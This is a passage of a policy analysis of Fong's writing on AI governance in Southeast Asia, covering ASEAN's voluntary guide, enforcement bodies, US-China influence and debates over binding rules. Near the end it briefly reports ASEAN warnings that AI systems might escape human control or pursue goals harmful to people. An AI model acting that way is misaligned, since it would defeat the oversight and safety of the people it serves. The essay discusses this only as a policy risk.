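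More national laws could also make it harder for companies to operate across the region, since a system might be classed as high-risk in Vietnam but not in Thailand. Fong acknowledges the danger of fragmentation but is fairly reassured that most governments' frameworks draw on the same international documents, including the OECD's AI principles, UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and the risk framework of the US standards institute, NIST. She also hoped that DEFA would bring standards closer together. Shared principles help, but companies would still have to file separate paperwork in each country unless governments accepted each other's assessments, which Vietnam's law encourages but does not require.

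### Who should enforce the rules?

In the 2026 article, Fong discusses giving the job to data-protection authorities, which already enforce privacy law. The EU's data-protection board has encouraged member states to appoint them as market surveillance authorities, the bodies that check whether AI systems on sale comply with the AI Act. Privacy officials from the G7 countries support a similar role, arguing that these agencies have experience of writing guidance, judging how AI affects people and acting when organisations misuse data.

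Asia has precedents, at least for writing policy. South Korea's privacy commission issued guidelines on generative AI in August 2025. Singapore's data-protection commission and its media and communications regulator jointly produced the country's AI governance framework and AI Verify, a toolkit for testing AI systems against governance principles.

Fong does not recommend the model for everyone. A privacy regulator knows about the data that goes into a system, but an AI regulator also has to understand how developers build the system, who supplies its parts and what it does in use. It must also coordinate with competition and consumer protection authorities. She thinks Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand are best placed to manage this, while others would first have to spend money on staff and equipment. The option is even further off for Cambodia, Myanmar and Timor-Leste because they have no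 general data-protection law for such an agency to enforce.

The region's newest plans rely mainly on bodies other than privacy regulators. Vietnam put its science ministry in charge, with other ministries in support. Gobind wants the Malaysian bill to work through existing bodies, including the health ministry for mental health, and is setting up an AI safety institute for research and testing. Fong considers Malaysia well suited to relying on its privacy regulator, and the country could still give that regulator a part, but it has not made the regulator central to its public plans.

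### American and Chinese influence

China has its own rules on generative AI and has promoted a Global AI Governance Initiative abroad. Fong finds that neither has had much effect on policy in Southeast Asia compared with European, American and UN documents. She suggests that China's approach to governance may be too different, or that governments in the region may prefer international forums because they don't want to take sides. That reluctance is understandable, given that the American AI plan of July 2025 openly aims to counter Chinese influence in international governance bodies.

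Chinese companies have more influence over the technology itself. They have built data centres in the region and offer cheap AI models that local developers can adapt. Fong reports that Chinese models' share of global use rose from 13 per cent at the start of 2025 to about 30 per cent at the end, though these figures don't show how popular the models are in Southeast Asia. John Lee reached a similar conclusion about the region in a brief for the Hudson Institute, an American think tank. He argued that the United States has a plan to win the technological contest, but that China has a better plan for the commercial one.

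Fong thinks wider use of Chinese models might eventually make governments more interested in Chinese ideas about regulation. This is possible, but her own evidence gives little reason to expect it. So far, countries have adopted Chinese technology without adopting China's rules, and a company can run a Chinese model under a law based on the EU's.

Fong gives Malaysia as an example of the resulting pressure. In May 2025 it announced a national AI system that used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In October it signed a trade agreement with the United States that discourages preferential economic cooperation with any country that "jeopardises essential US interests". Fong explains that if Malaysia ignored this provision, the American tariff on its goods could return to the 24 per cent Washington announced in April 2025. American companies also have a large stake in the country. Microsoft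 announced a US$2.2 billion investment there in 2024, while Huawei and Alibaba Cloud were matching American investments across the region, according to CSIS's *Beyond the Matrix*.

The tariff threat may already be weaker than she described, because the US Supreme Court struck down President Trump's tariffs around the time ISEAS published her paper on 23 February (China Briefing, 2026). The US can still put pressure on Malaysia in other ways, such as by restricting the advanced chips that Malaysian data centres need.

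## What does she think of ASEAN's AI guide, and who disagrees?

In *From Paper to Practice* (June 2024), Fong supports ASEAN's decision to issue voluntary guidance on AI but doubts that many companies have the money and staff to follow it. Other writers want ASEAN to adopt binding rules.

### The guide and its supplement

ASEAN's digital ministers endorsed the ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics on 2 February 2024. It is mainly for organisations that develop AI or use it in their products and services. It covers "traditional" AI, such as systems that recommend products or predict whether a borrower will repay, and leaves out military uses. Companies can adopt as much of it as they like, and it does not override national law.

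The guide has seven principles: transparency and explainability, fairness and equity, security and safety, human-centricity, privacy and data governance, accountability and integrity, and robustness and reliability. It advises companies to decide who is responsible for their AI, decide how much human involvement each system needs, manage their data and models carefully, and tell customers and staff how they use AI. A person might have to approve each decision made by a system that could do serious harm, while a system that suggests films could run without human involvement.

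In January 2025 ASEAN (2025) published a supplement on generative AI, this time for policymakers. It covers six risks: convincing mistakes, disinformation, deepfakes and fraud, copyright infringement, leaks of private data, and bias. Its recommendations fall into nine areas, including incident reporting, testing and safety research. Most are ideas for ASEAN to explore, such as a common understanding of how developers, cloud providers and the companies that use a model should share responsibility for it.

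### What she likes about it

AI services cross borders easily, so Fong sees value in a minimum set of safeguards that every member recognises. The guide gave countries without a policy a starting point and the others a common basis for making their rules compatible. Brunei later used it as a source for its own guide, which supports her on this point.

She also likes the emphasis on human control. ASEAN encourages developers to include a way for people to take over when a system causes harm, which she compares to a circuit breaker. A person in an autonomous car, for example, should be able to resume driving. She adds that keeping people involved makes it easier to decide who is accountable.

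Her third reason is that the guide deals with the whole organisation. She refers to the networking company Cisco's index that divides a company's readiness for AI into strategy, infrastructure, data, governance, talent and culture. A company that bought good security software but never trained its staff would still be unprepared. The drawback is that a company has to pay for all six.

### Who would pay, and who would do the work?

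One of the guide's examples shows how much staff time this can take, and it involves managers that a company with ten employees does not have. Aboitiz Group, a Philippine conglomerate, has a committee to oversee its AI models that includes the heads of information security, data protection, operations, risk and marketing.

Fong argues that the costs would burden small firms most and could widen the gap between them and large ones. She cites a Ponemon Institute study that found that large organisations spend more on compliance in total, but the smallest spend the most per head. A large company can hire its own experts, while a small one may need consultants.

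This is plausible for AI too, but the Ponemon figures are about data protection, where the law requires companies to comply. No small firm has to follow ASEAN's guide. It could still lose business if larger competitors used their safeguards to attract cautious customers, which is close to what Fong fears. It would have to bear the cost of complying only if a government made the guide's advice compulsory.

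ASEAN had anticipated part of her criticism. The guide acknowledges that a dedicated AI board may be too burdensome for smaller companies, and advises them to focus on the risks the board would manage. This is sensible, but a small company would still have to work out which of the guide's many other steps to skip.

Fong also points out that neglecting safeguards can be expensive. In a PwC survey, 16 per cent of companies worldwide said their worst recent data breach cost between US$500,000 and US$999,000, and another 16 per cent said between US$1 million and US$9 million. These figures cover data breaches in general, so it is hard to tell from them how much of that loss the guide would prevent.

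Companies might also struggle to find qualified staff. In a 2024 survey by ISACA, an association for technology professionals, 41 per cent of vacancies in privacy compliance and technical privacy took more than three months to fill. ISC2, which certifies cybersecurity specialists, estimated that the world was short of four million such specialists in 2023, including 2.7 million in the Asia-Pacific region. Fong gives no separate estimate for Southeast Asia.

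In the same ISC2 survey, however, 47 per cent of respondents reported that their organisations had cut security budgets, laid off staff or frozen hiring in the past year. Some employers apparently need more specialists than they are willing to pay for, and more training would not change that. Fong suggests that governments could help by raising the profession's status.

### Are governments and companies equally ready?

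Fong warns that a government can be well prepared for AI while its companies are not, or the reverse. She measures governments' readiness with the 2023 index by the British consultancy Oxford Insights, which covers government, the technology sector, and data and infrastructure. Singapore came first in Southeast Asia on all three, with Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand behind it in the overall scores.

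For companies, she used Cisco's 2023 survey, which sorted them into four groups. The table shows the two best-prepared, which Cisco calls pacesetters and chasers.

| Country | Pacesetters (fully prepared) | Chasers (moderately prepared) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 20% | 51% | 71% |
| Vietnam | 27% | 42% | 69% |
| Thailand | 20% | 44% | 64% |
| Philippines | 17% | 44% | 61% |
| Singapore | 13% | 35% | 48% |
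| Malaysia | 13% | 33% | 46% |

Singapore and Malaysia, which led the government index, came last on this measure. Fong concluded that anyone implementing the guide should look at both kinds of readiness.

The contrast may not be real, because Cisco asked managers how prepared they thought their companies were rather than testing the companies. Singaporean managers may have rated their companies lower because they knew more about what AI requires. Fong says in a footnote that the survey records perceptions, but she compares the results with the government index as if both measured readiness.

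Cisco also surveyed only organisations with 500 or more employees, so its figures don't cover the small firms she worries about most. Her World Bank study of Malaysia's small firms, which lagged despite many government programmes, is better evidence for her point.

### Her proposals

Most of the guide is about preventing harm. Fong wants governments to pay more attention to ex-post rules, which give victims redress afterwards. As a first step, she suggests covering AI-generated content in copyright law, because amending a law is usually quicker than drafting a new one. She also wants governments to keep their laws on online commerce up to date and to strengthen the police and courts.

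Copyright is a narrow starting point because it would help few victims of the cybercrime and disinformation she describes. She also recognises that redress depends on working institutions. In the World Bank's 2021 rankings for rule of law, ASEAN's high-income members averaged the 89th percentile, while Vietnam was near the 49th and Myanmar near the 6th. A new right to sue would do little for someone in Myanmar whose face appeared in a deepfake. She therefore thinks redress may be practical only in the more developed economies for now.

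She proposes introducing safeguards in stages, starting with the riskiest uses, to spread the cost for companies. She offers three ways to judge risk: the harm a system could do, the amount of sensitive data it collects, and the industry that uses it. These can conflict. For example, health care is a high-risk industry, but a hospital system that orders bed linen collects no patient data and could do little harm. Fong does not choose between them, although a regulator would have to.

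She also proposes matching grants or temporary tax breaks to help micro, small and medium-sized enterprises (MSMEs) train staff. ASEAN had already suggested short-term grants for companies starting to use AI, and incentives for start-ups that adopt governance tools. Fong's proposal more directly addresses the cost of following the guide, but she does not estimate what it would cost a government.

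Fong thinks ASEAN could take the cheaper step of publishing ready-made documents for managing the risks of AI. It already publishes model contract clauses for sending data across borders, which a small firm can use without having a lawyer draft its own.

She would also subsidise start-ups that develop tools to detect deepfakes, and offer companies grants or tax deductions for courses in red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail. ASEAN later described red teaming as good practice in its supplement, but AI developers were already doing it, so this isn't evidence that Fong influenced ASEAN.

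Her most unusual proposal is to monitor how AI changes people's thinking and behaviour. Fong worries that people will rely too much on AI and lose some of their ability to think critically, especially if they trust lifelike chatbots that seem to empathise with them. She is also concerned about dark patterns, designs that trick users into choices they would not otherwise make. The guide covers these too, but she goes further by asking governments to track slow changes across different groups of people. She doesn't explain how they could separate the effects of AI from those of social media or schooling. Still, Malaysia's digital minister has since voiced a similar concern about children and chatbots.

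### What became of the working group?

In the guide, ASEAN had recommended a regional working group. Fong wanted the group to focus first on the uses of AI that could do the most harm, and to set a timetable. She considered cybersecurity incidents and cross-border data transfers particularly urgent. She also suggested regional sandboxes, where companies could test products under supervision.

ASEAN set up its Working Group on AI Governance in March 2024, according to IMDA's *ASEAN Working Group on AI Governance (WG-AI)*, though her later study still describes the group as a proposal. IMDA, Singapore's media and communications regulator, chairs the group and led the guide's development. In January 2025 ASEAN widened the group's mandate to cover all its important AI initiatives. The group wrote the supplement and had held its fifth meeting by September 2025.

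In January 2026, ASEAN's digital ministers called for the group to lead efforts to harmonise policy and improve safety, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Hanoi Digital Declaration (6th ASEAN Digital Ministers' Meeting) including Artificial Intelligence commitments* (2026). ASEAN is also creating an AI Safety Network with a secretariat in Kuala Lumpur, as reported in Twentytwo13's *Asean Digital Ministers’ Meeting welcomes adoption of Asean Digital Masterplan 2030*.

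It is less clear that the group works as Fong wanted. IMDA lists tasks ranging from regional standards to workshops, but does not rank them by the harm they might prevent. The closest match to her timetable is the ASEAN Responsible AI Roadmap for 2025 to 2030. According to GovInsider's *Can ASEAN unify its AI governance?*, the roadmap sets common baselines but lets members adopt them at their own pace.

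Small firms may get more attention in 2027, when Singapore chairs ASEAN. Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, plans to focus on them and to bring members' approaches to AI governance closer together, according to *Singapore to advance AI agenda as Asean chair* (Goh, 2026).

### Voluntary or binding rules?

When ASEAN released the guide in February 2024, Fong told CNBC that its light-touch approach reflected the large differences between members in digital capability, regulation and the rule of law. She wanted a forum where governments could coordinate and help those that were behind. In December she told CNBC that the approach also suited a bloc without a central legislature. But she warned that a country needs basic regulations in place before it can credibly pursue AI, and that harm could come "fast and hard" without oversight.

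Another reason Fong gives in her study is that officials who write detailed rules from above may not understand how companies work or how much different firms can manage. Their safeguards could then be too strict for some companies and discourage innovation. She prefers to build rules from the bottom up, starting with what organisations learn in practice. She admits that voluntary guidance could be ineffective, and she wants governments to legislate quickly against crimes committed with AI.

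Ngo Di Lan, a researcher at the Diplomatic Academy of Vietnam, welcomed the guide but, in *Beyond the Guide* (Fulcrum, 2024), called for talks on a binding treaty or code of conduct for high-risk AI, particularly military AI. Ngo mainly feared that weapons able to choose and attack targets without meaningful human control could start or escalate a conflict by accident. Ngo also wanted the agreement to cover the use of the most advanced models in critical decisions.

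Fong's arguments do not really apply to the military part of this proposal. A ban on certain weapons would place no burden on a small software company, and armies do not need the same freedom to experiment as start-ups. Her objections apply better to civilian systems, where Ngo's treaty would cover a wide range of subjects and require regulators in every country. Fong and Ngo agree about the working group, although Ngo also wanted each government to appoint an AI ambassador.

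Kyle Dane Ballogan, a Philippine political science graduate, made a broader case for hard law in *From Soft Law to Hard Rules*, published in Modern Diplomacy in January 2026. Ballogan argued that voluntary guidance cannot deal with cross-border disinformation and cyberattacks, and that members have adopted ASEAN's guidance unevenly. Ballogan wanted ASEAN to learn from the EU's AI Act, including its risk classes, sanctions, technical assistance and phased deadlines. The article cites ASEAN's 2002 treaty on smoke haze as proof that members can agree to binding rules.

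Indonesia, the source of much of the haze, did not ratify the haze treaty until 2014, and an AI treaty could be delayed in the same way. But ASEAN negotiated DEFA, a binding treaty that Fong supported, without a legislature, which weakens one of her arguments. Ballogan's phased deadlines also resemble the phase-in period she proposed for DEFA. Her stronger objection is that many governments could not yet enforce an AI treaty and may not know what it should require.

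DEFA could also make the difference between voluntary and binding rules less clear. Its negotiators were writing the guide's seven principles into the agreement, according to GovInsider. But the agreement's AI provisions probably only commit governments to cooperate, so companies may still be free to ignore the principles.

Binding rules could even help small firms by requiring every AI supplier to share its test results. Most small firms will buy AI systems, not build them, and they cannot check a system without those results. ASEAN suggests that buyers ask for such information in their contracts, but a small firm has little power to negotiate with a large technology company. Fong is right that compliance costs can hurt small firms, but she gives less attention to rules that would put the cost on their suppliers.

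Vietnam's AI law will provide some evidence. Two days before it took effect, an industry association whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google asked for an 18-month moratorium. Kashyap (2026), in *If AI Rules Must Wait, Southeast Asia Should Set the Terms*, accepted that a delay can be reasonable but wanted governments to use the time to settle what suppliers must disclose, what records banks and hospitals must keep, and who responds when a system fails.

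Others have taken positions closer to Fong's. Trajano (2025), in *Charting ASEAN’s Path to AI Governance*, also defended a voluntary framework because countries differ so much in infrastructure and capability. A less certain commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, questioned whether the members' separate paths were only a temporary necessity and noted ASEAN's limited power to enforce rules.

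Neither Ngo nor Ballogan mentions Fong, so they were disagreeing with her position without responding to her study.

### Risks she leaves out

Fong concentrates on harms that were already happening or seemed close, such as fraud, deepfakes, disinformation, data breaches and copyright infringement. She does not discuss autonomous weapons, the use of AI to make biological weapons, or AI systems that escape human control in either her 2024 study or her 2026 article in Fulcrum. On employment, she writes mainly about a shortage of specialists in the study and does not consider people who might lose their jobs to AI.

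ASEAN has gone further in its own guidance, warning in the supplement that generative AI could help people make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and that autonomous systems might one day pursue goals that harm human interests. In January 2025 it described a broad consensus that AI could not yet escape human control. Less than two years later, Malaysia was planning to legislate for that danger. Chua and colleagues also include managing catastrophic risks among the areas where Southeast Asian countries could work together.

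The omission matters for her proposals because redress requires a victim who can sue and an offender whom a court can reach, so it would be of little use after a biological attack. Learning from practice, which she prefers, has a similar limit because it works best when early mistakes are small enough to correct. Staged safeguards and red teaming would be more useful against such dangers, but Fong proposes them mainly for ordinary businesses, which are unlikely to build the most powerful models.
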